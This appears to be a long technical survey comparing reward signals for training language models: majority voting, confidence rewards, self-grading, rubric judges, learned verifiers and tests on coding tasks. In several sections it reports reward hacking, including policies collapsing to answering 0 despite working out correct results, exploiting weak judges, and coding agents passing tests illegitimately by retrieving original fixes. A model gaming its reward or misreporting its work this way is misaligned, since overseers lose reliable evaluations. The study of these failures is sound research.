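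### Sixteen answers and a vote

In majority-vote training, the policy writes several solutions to a problem, and a program extracts their final answers. The most common answer becomes the label. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. After each update, the policy writes new solutions for the next vote.

Suppose 7 of 16 solutions end in 12, 5 end in 15, and the other 4 end in four different numbers. The vote goes to 12, so the 7 solutions that end in 12 get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward of 7/16 and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.5. Each solution that ends in 12 then gets a value of +1.13, and every other solution gets −0.88. Training makes solutions with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. The values are the same whether the correct answer is 12 or 15, so if it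 is 15, training makes the five correct solutions less likely.

Rewarding the most common answer also tends to increase its lead. If the policy gives one answer 45% of the time and another 35%, with the rest spread thinly, the first answer wins a vote among 16 samples about two thirds of the time. Once training has shifted those shares to 60% and 25%, it wins about 95% of votes. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove for a simplified model of training on a single problem that almost every policy converges on whichever answer was most common at the start, unless something keeps its answers varied.

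### When the first majority is good enough

Voting can still raise accuracy, because the most common answer is right more often than a single sample is. In a set of 100 questions, for example, the correct answer might be the most common one on 50, with half the samples. On the other 50, a wrong answer might be the most common, while the correct one gets a fifth of the samples. A single sample is then right 35% of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 50%. It can't rise further, and the model no longer gives the correct answer to any of the other 50 questions.

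Training a model on its own votes can produce large real gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 solutions per problem, and tested it on competition problems from outside the training data. With each of three training sets, peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's. On the two easier sets, voting did about as well as training with the true answers. On the hardest, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, voting reached 75% of the accuracy that true answers gave.

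Difficulty matters because a wrong answer gets the most votes more often on hard problems. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-7B trained directly on the test questions, once with rewards based on its own votes and once with rewards based on the true answers. The last column is a new calculation from the paper's figures.

| Benchmark | Before training | Majority vote | True answers | Share of the possible gain that voting achieved |
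|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hardest) | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% | 26% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% | 39% |
| MATH-500 (easiest) | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 67% |

The policy in the fourth column trained on the answers to its own test, so its scores show how much there was to gain from correct labels but don't measure ability on new problems. On AIME 2024, agreement among the samples rose much faster when training used votes than when it used true answers. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125, after agreement had reached its limit.

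A model's earlier training also affects how well majority-vote training works. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied majority-vote training to several small models. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose pretraining included an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, kept its gains. The researchers then gave Llama 3.2 3B similar preparation, training it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. Llama then improved under majority-vote training too, but it didn't when the 43,500 examples contained only the final solutions. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. Llama often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not justify them.

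Not every gain comes from correct votes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that even incorrect majority votes can improve reasoning. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Rahman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which random rewards sometimes did as well as correct ones. Almost any reward may help a model finish its solutions and present its answers in the expected format. Practice on one question can therefore improve performance on another, so the limit in the 100-question example is not strict.

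### From agreement to collapse

Accuracy stops rising because the model commits to the first majority answer. It later falls because the model can make its votes agree more easily by giving the same answer to every question.

On DAPO, the policy that Shafayat and colleagues trained was most accurate after about 400–600 steps. Its accuracy then collapsed, while its reward and its KL divergence from the original model jumped. By step 1,200, it responded to every problem with incoherent text and the answer 1. A policy trained on the true answers kept improving over the same period.

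Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using majority voting to assign the reward. The policy improved at first, but its performance collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, one question asked how to prepare a sugar solution, and another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel with friction. The policy worked out the correct result for each, 68.4 grams for the first and a formula for the second, but then gave 0 as its final answer. All the sampled answers agreed, so both responses earned the full reward. Training had made the policy stop reporting solutions that it could still work out.

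A default answer such as 0 may spread because solutions to hard questions often disagree. If 14 of 16 solutions end in 14 different numbers and the other two end in 0, then 0 wins the vote. Correct answers differ from question to question, but the same default can win on many hard questions, and each win makes the model more likely to give it on every question. This would fit Shafayat and colleagues' finding that collapse came sooner on DAPO than on an easier dataset.

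Small datasets are safer, and this may be partly because they soon stop producing differences in reward. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the policy soon gave the same answer every time it attempted a given problem. Because every answer to that problem then earned the same reward, training had almost nothing more to change, and accuracy stayed high. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the policy's answers differ. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* also finds that small datasets prevent collapse.

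Wrong labels alone don't seem to cause it. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 70% of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science. Those labels stayed fixed throughout training, whereas majority-vote labels change with the policy. If the policy drifts towards answering 0, the labels also change to 0.

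### How much variety prevents commitment

One defence is to add an exploration term to the training objective, meaning any term that keeps the policy's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang calculate how strong this term has to be. In their simplest model, a problem has n possible answers, and the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample matches it. A second term, with weight c, pulls the policy towards giving all n answers equally often.

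Let M be the share of the leading answer, and suppose the others are equally common. The reward raises the leading answer's score at a rate of M(M − S), where S is the sum of the squared probabilities. The exploration term lowers it at a rate of c(M − 1/n). Setting the two equal and simplifying gives

c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

The right-hand side is 1/n when all answers are equally common, and it reaches its maximum of n/(4(n − 1)) when M is one half. These two values separate three regimes. With ten possible answers they are 0.10 and 0.28:

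- Below 0.10, the policy commits to one answer.
- Above 0.28, it ends up giving all ten answers equally often.
- In between, the outcome depends on where it starts. A policy whose leading answer has a 20% share avoids commitment if c is above 0.18, but at a 40% share c has to be above 0.27.

Commitment is therefore easiest to prevent early. The top regime does not help find correct answers, because a policy that gives every answer equally often is only guessing.

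Developers can add a bonus for rare answers, equal to c times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group. In a group of G samples where all but one agree, the majority vote gives the common answer 1 more than the odd one, while the bonus gives the odd one c × log(G − 1) more. The odd answer therefore gets the higher total reward if c is above 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.51 for groups of eight. This assumes that the bonus is added before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Hwang and Hwang calculate that c has to be about two to three times as large if the bonus is added afterwards.

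The test used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems, chosen so that the leading answer was initially wrong for half of them. Without a bonus, 66–79% of the tracked problems had collapsed to one answer after 200 steps. A bonus of 0.6 reduced this to 2% or less when added before the division, but left 62–77% collapsed when added after it.

The bonus that prevented collapse also reduced the gain in single-sample accuracy. Majority-vote training raised that accuracy from 35.4% to 48.1% without the bonus, but only to 36.5% with it. However, the bonus kept more correct answers available. At least one of 32 samples was correct on 71.0% of problems with the bonus and on 56.1% without it. When a step-level reward model chose among 32 samples, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it. The untrained model reached 60.3% with the same selection method, so a developer with that reward model would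 have done better on these problems by skipping the training.

No bonus of this kind can correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in the simplified model, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their order. Moving the correct answer from second place to first requires information about which answer is correct, for example from a verifier.

### Rewarding confidence

A confidence reward needs no vote, so it also works when there is no final answer to compare. One version, self-certainty, uses the probabilities that the policy gives to all V tokens in its vocabulary before it writes the next one. The reward at each position is

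−log V − (average of log p over all V tokens)

and the whole response earns the average over its positions. The reward is zero when every token is equally likely, and it rises as the policy becomes more certain.

With a vocabulary of four tokens, a policy that gives one token 97% probability and the others 1% each earns a reward of 2.1. If it gives the first token 99.97% and the others 0.01% each, it earns 5.5, though its output hardly changes. Unlike a majority-vote reward, which can't exceed 1, this reward has no maximum, because it keeps growing as the unlikely tokens become less likely.

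The formula does not depend on whether the response is correct. A repetitive string is easy to predict, so it can earn a high reward. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Co-rewarding* as a typical failure of such training. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which remained stable on mathematics with majority voting, collapsed after about 200 steps.

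In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to the steps of a solution. They sample several solutions to a problem and collect the different final answers. At each step of a solution, they check which of those answers is most likely under the policy. In correct solutions, the solution's own final answer tends to become the most likely early and remain so, while in incorrect ones the most likely answer keeps changing for longer. The reward is higher when the solution's own answer is the most likely at more of the steps, and when the last step at which it isn't comes early. A separate bonus encourages less predictable steps.

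With this reward, Llama 3.2 3B reached 51.2% on MATH-500, close to the 51.8% it reached when the reward used true answers. The method shares a weakness with voting. A policy that always answered 0 would favour 0 at every step and so be perfectly consistent. Only the bonus for unpredictable steps discourages this.

### Labels that change more slowly than the policy

If collapse occurs because the labels follow the policy, the simplest remedy is to keep the labels fixed. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem and used the stored results as labels throughout training. Training was much more stable than with fresh votes, and accuracy was comparable. A policy that started to answer 1 to everything would lose reward. But the labels never improve, even when the policy does.

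Shafayat and colleagues also tried training only on the easiest third of DAPO. Developers can find these problems without true answers by choosing those on which the model's votes agree most. The policy did not collapse in three passes over the data, and it was about as accurate as one trained on all of DAPO with true answers. Agreement quickly reached about 0.9, so the policy could gain little more reward by cheating. They caution that longer training could still lead to collapse.

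Early stopping worked too. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so true answers for 1% of DAPO (about 174 problems) were enough to find a good stopping point.

*Co-rewarding* takes its labels from a source other than the policy's latest answers to the same question. In the first version, the policy answers each question and a rephrased copy of it, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. In the example with 16 solutions, suppose the correct answer is 15, and it wins the vote on the rephrased question by 8 to 5. The five correct solutions to the original question now earn the reward, and the seven that end in 12 don't. But 12 won the original vote, so it becomes the label for the rephrased question and penalises the eight correct solutions there. So when the two votes differ, the updates push the policy in opposite directions instead of strengthening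 one wrong answer. If the same wrong answer wins both votes, training still reinforces it, and a policy that answers 0 to every question still earns the full reward.

In the second version, a slowly changing copy of the policy, called the teacher, does the voting. After each step, its parameters become

α × (old teacher) + (1 − α) × (current policy)

where α rises during training, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. With α at 0.99, the teacher takes about 69 steps to move halfway to a policy that has changed. A policy that suddenly began to answer 0 would earn nothing until the teacher did the same, which makes the shortcut unattractive at first. The stored labels that Shafayat and colleagues used correspond to an α of 1. A third version has the teacher vote on the rephrased questions.

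These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base, with problems from the MATH benchmark as training data.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 20.9% | 3.8% | 27.8% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 54.2% | 17.2% | 87.3% |
| Self-certainty | 80.2% | 50.8% | 15.7% | 80.7% |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% | 89.8% |
| Votes on rephrased questions | 81.2% | 51.2% | 15.1% | 93.7% |
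| Votes by a slow teacher | 80.8% | 53.5% | 14.5% | 92.4% |
| Both combined | 81.4% | 54.1% | 13.3% | 91.0% |

The new rewards beat ordinary majority voting by one to five points on three benchmarks and lost slightly on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The combined version wasn't consistently better than its parts. Much of the rise on GSM8K probably came from learning to present answers properly, because the untrained model already solved 72.4% of MATH-500, which is harder. The main benefit Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report is stable training where other self-evaluated rewards collapse. The table understates this benefit because none of the majority-vote scores come from a collapsed policy.

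Yang, Xia and colleagues reduce the influence of questions on which the samples give very few different answers, and use the policy's confidence to improve the vote. Together, the changes raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over the three benchmarks in the earlier table from 51.6% to 53.8%, a small part of the gap to the 78.7% reached by training on the true answers.

### A model that grades its own writing

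An essay has no final answer to vote on, so a model that rewards its own writing has to grade it. The best-known early example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Meta and New York University. A version of Llama 2 70B wrote several answers to each prompt and graded them against a short list of criteria. The highest- and lowest-graded answers became a preference pair for DPO, and the updated model did the grading in the next round. Over three rounds, the model's answers scored better on a benchmark, and its grades agreed more with human rankings. However, its answers also grew longer, and another language model judged the benchmark. Three rounds are too few to show whether quality would have fallen later.

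A second 2024 paper, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* by Pan and colleagues, found over-optimisation without any training. One language model edited an essay and also acted as judge, grading each draft and suggesting changes. The judge's ratings rose over successive drafts, while human ratings stayed level or fell. The gap depended on the model's size and on how much of the conversation the writer and judge shared.

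Using one model as both writer and judge removes a useful check. If the model has learned a false claim, it may include the claim in an essay and then approve it when grading, whereas another model might reject it. Sampling more drafts or running more rounds doesn't help, because the same error affects every draft and every grade.

Later work suggests that the problem persists in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) for the concern that gains on self-graded checklists may not carry over to stronger evaluators. It also cites a case in which policies learned to add long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues use a separate judge in their own experiments, which lets them vary the judge's quality while keeping everything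 else the same.

### A separate judge with a checklist

A rubric is a checklist written for one prompt, with a weight for each criterion. For a medical question, it might require an answer to name a certain drug and mention a side effect. A language model judges each criterion separately, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

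Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the results but had no part in training. At regular checkpoints, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly accepted and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. The panel also compared the trained policy with the original on a scale from 1 to 7, without a rubric.

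| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejected | Change in overall quality, judged without a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

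Some of these rejected criteria would appear even without exploitation, because a judge's random mistakes also turn failures into passes. The increase during training is better evidence of exploitation, and it occurred only with the weak judge. Repeating the weak-judge run in medicine with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave nearly the same increase.

With the weak judge, the policy's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, showed the usual rise and fall, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising when training ended.

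The judges made three common kinds of mistake. They marked a criterion with several requirements as met when the answer met only some of them, treated something as stated when the answer only hinted at it, or accepted a related point in place of the exact one. Each kind made up about a third of 53,447 cases. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were almost identical. This suggests that a still stronger judge would make the same kinds of mistake less often, and a policy could still learn to exploit them.

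### Whether a stronger judge is enough

In these runs, the stronger judge did more than delay the growth of exploitation, since the share of wrongly accepted criteria had not risen by the end of training. But over-optimisation still occurred because the rubric was itself a flawed proxy. One policy was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge. The panel preferred its answers to the original policy's on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubrics. Without them, the same three models preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

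The trained policy's answers were more complete, but the panel rated them lower for accuracy, relevance and especially conciseness. The rubrics had encouraged this by giving about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to errors or faults it should avoid. Listing facts that belong in a medical answer is much easier than listing every way in which one could mislead. With this weighting, a policy could gain reward by adding material, and its answers came to contain more claims, including more false ones.

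HealthBench also uses rubrics that mostly reward content, so the rising score with the strong judge doesn't show whether the answers improved. The comparison without rubrics has a weakness too, because language models made it and may share some preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether giving faults more weight would solve the problem.

They did find the policy's own probabilities useful as a warning that training has gone on too long. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Within each run, the shrinking of the gap correlated with the panel's rubric scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in those scores. With the weak judge, the training reward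 kept climbing and gave no such warning. Because the gap follows rubric scores, though, it would probably miss the decline in quality that the panel found only when judging without the rubrics.

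## The four kinds of reward on the same coding tasks

Rewards can only be compared fairly on the same task, since a reward that suits emails may fail at program repair. Several studies compare rewards on the same coding tasks, where a benchmark's own tests provide a common gold reward. None of them compares all four kinds of reward or trains a reward model on drafts and their revisions. Their reward models instead learn from attempts whose results are known, normally from running tests.

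*Satori-SWE* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. Its policy revises earlier patches, and the paper uses the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified to compare a learned reward model, similarity to the accepted patch, tests and the policy's own refinement.

### Rewarding the gain from one patch to the next

The policy receives a bug report, the relevant code and five earlier patches for the same bug, and writes a new patch. Zeng, Shen and colleagues trained it in three stages from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They first fine-tuned the model on the real patches for 1,470 issues, each with explanatory reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3. This model then wrote five patches for each of another 1,470 issues, and they trained a fresh copy of Qwen to write the real patch when shown those five. Models that skipped this second stage did not improve on earlier patches, even when a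 reward model chose the best ones to show them. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 22,102 further issues.

The reward model also started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It receives the bug report, the file to change and one candidate patch, and predicts whether the patch fixes the bug. Its training data were 56,797 patches for 1,889 issues, with each patch labelled individually as a success or a failure rather than compared in pairs.

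If R is the reward model's score, the training reward is

R(new patch) + [R(new patch) − average R of the earlier patches] + format term

The part in square brackets is the gain from revision. If the earlier patches score 0.2 on average and the new one scores 0.7, the gain is 0.5 and the first two terms add up to 1.2. The format term rewards similarity to the accepted patch and drops to zero if the new patch fails a syntax check.

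Over several rounds, the gains add up to the last score minus the first. Scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 give gains of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, which total 0.6, so a policy can't get extra reward by breaking a patch and then fixing it. If it were rewarded only for the gain, it could get more reward by deliberately writing a bad first patch, but in training the earlier patches came from other models or from an earlier version of the policy.

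Rewarding the gain does not prevent over-optimisation. The earlier patches' scores are fixed before the policy writes anything, so the patch with the largest gain is also the patch with the highest score. If the reward model overrates a patch, the gain is too large by the same amount. Zeng, Shen and colleagues prove that R never falls between rounds if the policy always chooses the highest-scoring next patch, but they do not prove that the patches work.

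### Similarity, a reward model, or both

They compared rewards by training the same starting model in three ways and giving each policy the files that needed changing. The last column is a new calculation from their figures.

| Training reward | Issues fixed (of 500) | Patches with valid syntax | Fixed issues as a share of valid patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 137.0 | 427 | 32% |
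| Similarity to the accepted patch | 140.7 | 478 | 29% |
| Reward model | 171.0 | 404 | 42% |
| Both | 179.3 | 471 | 38% |

Training on similarity produced 51 more valid patches but fixed fewer than four additional issues. Training with the reward model fixed 34 more issues but introduced more syntax errors. Similarity had seemed more useful in SWE-RL, where the policy had much more to learn about the edit format.

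Using both rewards produced 67 more valid patches than using the reward model alone, but fixed only about eight more issues. If the extra patches had worked as often as the other valid ones, they would have fixed about 28, so most of the patches with repaired syntax were probably wrong anyway. Some of the improvement may also come from the syntax check rather than similarity.

Zeng, Shen and colleagues did not train a policy on test results, so this experiment can't rank tests against the other two rewards.

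### Choosing among finished patches

They did use tests for selection. They sampled up to 50 patches per issue from the trained policy and selected one using either the reward model or tests. The tests were the project's existing ones plus new ones that a model wrote to try to reproduce the bug. If several patches passed, they picked one of those at random. For self-refinement, the policy wrote five patches, received them as input and wrote five more, for up to four rounds.

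Selection by the reward model became unstable as the number of patches grew. Tests worked poorly with few patches and better with many, while self-refinement worked well with few. With ten patches per issue, the average times were 92.8 seconds for tests, 18.1 for the reward model and 16.6 for self-refinement. Writing the patches took nearly all of the time for the reward model and self-refinement, so scoring patches with a reward model adds little time compared with running tests.

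The policy had learned to refine by training against the reward model, so self-refinement is not an independent signal here. It removes the need to run the reward model at selection time, but it should also repeat some of the reward model's mistakes. The same training makes the reward model a worse selector. It had already made the policy's patches score highly, so the few that scored even higher were more likely to be overrated.

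The complete system, which searched for the relevant files itself, fixed 35.8% of issues in one attempt. It fixed 41.6% when the reward model and tests together chose among 50 patches. SWE-RL had needed ten times as many patches for a similar result.

### Equal at selection, unequal in training

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, found a case where comparing reward models at selection, which is quick, and then training with the best one would have gone badly wrong. They trained two reward models, which they call verifiers, on 20,000 records of coding agents at work. Each verifier receives the full record and the final patch and is asked whether the agent succeeded. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes" as opposed to "no".

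Verifier A's training data had two successes for every failure and came from several agents and collections of tasks. Verifier B's had four failures for every success and came from one agent and one collection. Using A to select among 32 attempts raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, and using B raised it by 4.5. When used as the reward in reinforcement learning, A produced steady improvement, but B made training unstable, and training eventually collapsed.

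Selection depends only on which attempt has the highest score, whereas reinforcement learning uses all the scores. Suppose two working attempts score 0.9 and 0.3, and two failed ones score 0.8 and 0.2. Selection picks the working attempt that scored 0.9. The training algorithm, which compares scores within a group as GRPO does, gives the four attempts values of +1.15, −0.82, +0.82 and −1.15. It therefore makes the working attempt that scored 0.3 less likely and the failed attempt that scored 0.8 more likely.

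Shum and colleagues propose two further measures. One is ranking accuracy (usually called AUC), the chance that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one. In the example it is 75%, because three of the four success-failure pairs are in the right order. The other is calibration error, which is calculated by sorting attempts into ten bins by score and averaging the gap between each bin's mean score and its success rate. If attempts that score about 0.9 succeed 60% of the time, that bin has a gap of 0.3. Verifier A's ranking accuracy was 9.5 points higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large.

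They conclude that ranking and calibration both matter for training, but A and B differ in both, so the comparison can't separate them. Ranking probably matters more with this algorithm, because it subtracts the average score. If every score were 0.2 too high, the subtraction would remove the error. Uneven errors would remain. For example, a failed attempt scored 0.8 gets almost the same training signal as a working one scored 0.9, even though the order is right. The paper's mathematical argument for calibration uses a simpler algorithm that doesn't subtract the average.

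The ranking measure has a weakness too. It pools 16,000 attempts at 500 issues, while training compares only attempts at the same issue. A verifier could score well on the measure partly by recognising easy issues, much as part of the correlation for Landesberg's judge came from differences between prompts.

A verifier can select working patches about as often as a better-calibrated one. In a test on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, a verifier trained on four failures per success had a calibration error of 0.299, compared with 0.121 for one trained on two successes per failure. The first selected a working patch for 71.8% of issues and the second for 71.0%.

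*BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for keeping scores on a meaningful scale. The paper compares reward models trained to predict a numerical grade for each patch, to rank pairs of patches, or to do both. Policies trained against these versions with PPO fixed 39.2%, 38.8% and 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified issues, respectively. Predicting a grade sets the zero point of the scores, which ranking alone doesn't do. The combined version's lead is small, though larger than the half-point variation the paper reports between training runs.

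Their results also show that training against a reward model can raise success rates more than using it to select patches. Reranking a fine-tuned policy's patches raised its success rate from 23.4% to 26.1%, while PPO against the same kind of score raised it to 38.3%.

Verifiers need a lot of training data before they are safe even for selecting among attempts. When Shum and colleagues trained verifiers on fewer than 5,000 examples, success could fall as the number of attempts rose towards 32, which is over-optimisation under quite light pressure. With more than 20,000 examples, success generally kept rising. Verifiers must also be able to read long records, since one limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the attempts.

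### Training on a learned score or on test results

*ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between a learned reward and tests. GPT-4o-mini wrote programming questions with about 20 tests each, and the researchers removed any test that a stronger model's solution failed. This left 87,149 questions with an average of 16 tests each.

They then sampled 16 programs per question and built about 300,000 preference pairs from the test results. In each pair, the winner had to pass more than 80% of the tests and lead the loser by more than 40 percentage points. The loser had to pass at least one test, because many programs that passed none had only a trivial fault, such as a missing package. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

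Three policies were trained on a hard subset of the questions, either with this reward model or with a reward given only when the code passed every test. The figures are averages over several coding benchmarks.

| Starting policy | Before training | Reward model | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4% | 49.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2% | 55.3% | 55.9% |

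Tests and the reward model gave nearly equal results for the two policies that had already learned to follow instructions, but the base model did clearly better with tests. Both rewards improved the base model's results on HumanEval by more than 20 points. On LiveCodeBench, the reward model lowered the base model's score from 28.7% to 25.7%, while tests left it almost unchanged. On one part of BigCodeBench, the reward model lowered the score from 45.8% to 41.9%, while tests raised it to 48.6%.

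Zeng, Jiang and colleagues suspect reward hacking but show no examples of it. Another possible explanation is that the base model's programs were unfamiliar to the reward model, which was trained only on programs by the instruction-tuned version of Qwen. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports that learned critics of unfinished coding work can also be sensitive to a change of policy.

The same reward model was good at selecting programs. When it chose among 16 programs by Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 47.7%, compared with 40.9% for Llama's single most likely answer. Three general-purpose reward models that rank highly on RewardBench reached between 37.3% and 42.5%. Increasing the number of programs from 16 to 64 raised the first reward model's average to 49.3%, but its accuracy on MBPP fell from 76.5% to 74.6%. The drop may be an early sign of over-optimisation or just chance.

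Shum and colleagues trained coding agents with different rewards, all starting from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training with tests and training with their final verifier gave similar results, and combining the two rewards gave better ones.

| Training reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
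| Verifier | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Both | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the combined reward reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The combined reward is the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, plus 1 if the tests pass and minus 0.5 if the work is unfinished. A failed attempt can therefore never earn more than a successful one, and the verifier only affects the ranking of attempts with the same test result. This limits what a policy can gain by misleading the verifier, but wrong patches that pass the tests still earn at least 1.

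Tests can also be the worse reward when the policy hardly ever passes them. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly refining all of it rather than writing it from left to right. When one of these models, DiffuCoder, was trained on tests, its reward stayed near zero throughout. The resulting policy scored 53.9% on HumanEval, while one trained on similarity to a reference solution scored 65.7%. However, the policy trained on tests scored 0.6 points higher on MBPP and 1.1 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

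The study's best reward was a static checker, a program that looks for faults such as undefined names without running the code. It reached 67.1% on HumanEval and narrowly beat the test-based reward on the other two benchmarks. But a reward given only for putting the code in an extractable format reached 65.2% on HumanEval, so the large differences there may have little to do with how well each reward measures correctness. The study also counted a problem as solved only if three separate attempts all passed, which favours consistent policies.

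Stronger policies have the opposite problem, since they can pass tests by cheating. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that a policy trained with tests passed 28.6% of tasks on three versions of SWE-bench by illegitimate means, such as retrieving the original fix. Filtering out tasks with unsuitable tests and monitoring the agent's behaviour cut this to 0.6%, and legitimate successes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

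### Why tests and a learned verifier work better together

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied the same combination for selecting among an agent's attempts. A 32-billion-parameter agent made 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. A second agent examined the project and wrote new tests, and a 14-billion-parameter verifier scored each attempt from its record and final patch.

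The combined method first shortlists the attempts that the verifier scores highest. It removes those that do worse on the project's existing tests, then picks the remaining attempt that passes the most new tests, using the verifier's score to break ties.

| Selection method | Issues fixed | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% | 0% |
| Verifier | 42.8% | 28% |
| Tests | 43.7% | 31% |
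| Both | 51.0% | 55% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% | 100% |

Each method alone soon stopped improving as the number of attempts grew. The combination did better because the two methods fail in different ways. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the best-ranked working patches from the best-ranked broken ones, which left many ties that the verifier could break. On a few issues, up to 10% of the tests passed a broken patch and failed a working one. Shortlisting limited the effect of these misleading tests, and without it the result fell to 49.8%.

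The verifier's weakness was that it relied partly on the agent's claims. Success fell from 42.8% to 41.4% when Jain and colleagues removed the agent's commentary from the record, and to 37.6% when only the patch remained. In one failed attempt, the verifier's attention concentrated on remarks such as the agent's assurance that the fix worked. The commentary is useful evidence while the agent has no incentive to exaggerate. Reinforcement learning against this verifier would create one, although Jain and colleagues did not try that. Li and colleagues got their best training results with a reward model that received only the patch and not the bug report, which reached 40.7% compared with 38.9% with full context.

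Better tests raised success more than extra attempts did. Five more attempts per issue raised success from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent raised it to 49.3%. But model-written tests may help a stronger policy little. When Shum and colleagues used two test-based methods to choose among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the success rates were 65.0% and 67.6%, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt. Choosing with their verifier gave 74.6%.

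### The signals compared

Tests have an advantage in all these comparisons because they also serve as the gold reward. Ye and colleagues note that benchmark tests accept some wrong patches. A reward model trained on test results can learn to accept the same kinds of wrong patches, and these benchmarks would not detect the error.

The results may not carry over to writing. Essays have no tests that could label the reward model's training data, be combined with its score or check the final result. A reward model for writing has to learn from votes or edits, which have their own biases. Similarity to a reference may also be more useful for prose than for code, since Chang and colleagues found that word overlap did almost as well as a reward model on open-ended questions.

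In the table, an asterisk marks a cell that rests on one study. All of the self-refinement row and the three times listed come from *Satori-SWE*, and the times are for ten patches per issue. None of the studies used votes or confidence as a training reward, so it is unknown whether the collapse that majority voting caused in mathematics would also occur on these tasks. The last column covers only the comparisons on shared coding tasks. The studies don't report how far reinforcement learning moved their policies in KL divergence, so the pressure it applied can't be ranked against the pressure from selection.

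| Signal | What it needs | Cost | Typical failure | Strongest search pressure tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | Tens of thousands of attempts with known results | Training the model, then a quick score per attempt; 18.1 seconds per issue* | Overrates some failed attempts, especially if trained on little data or on another policy's work | Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty; best-of-64* |
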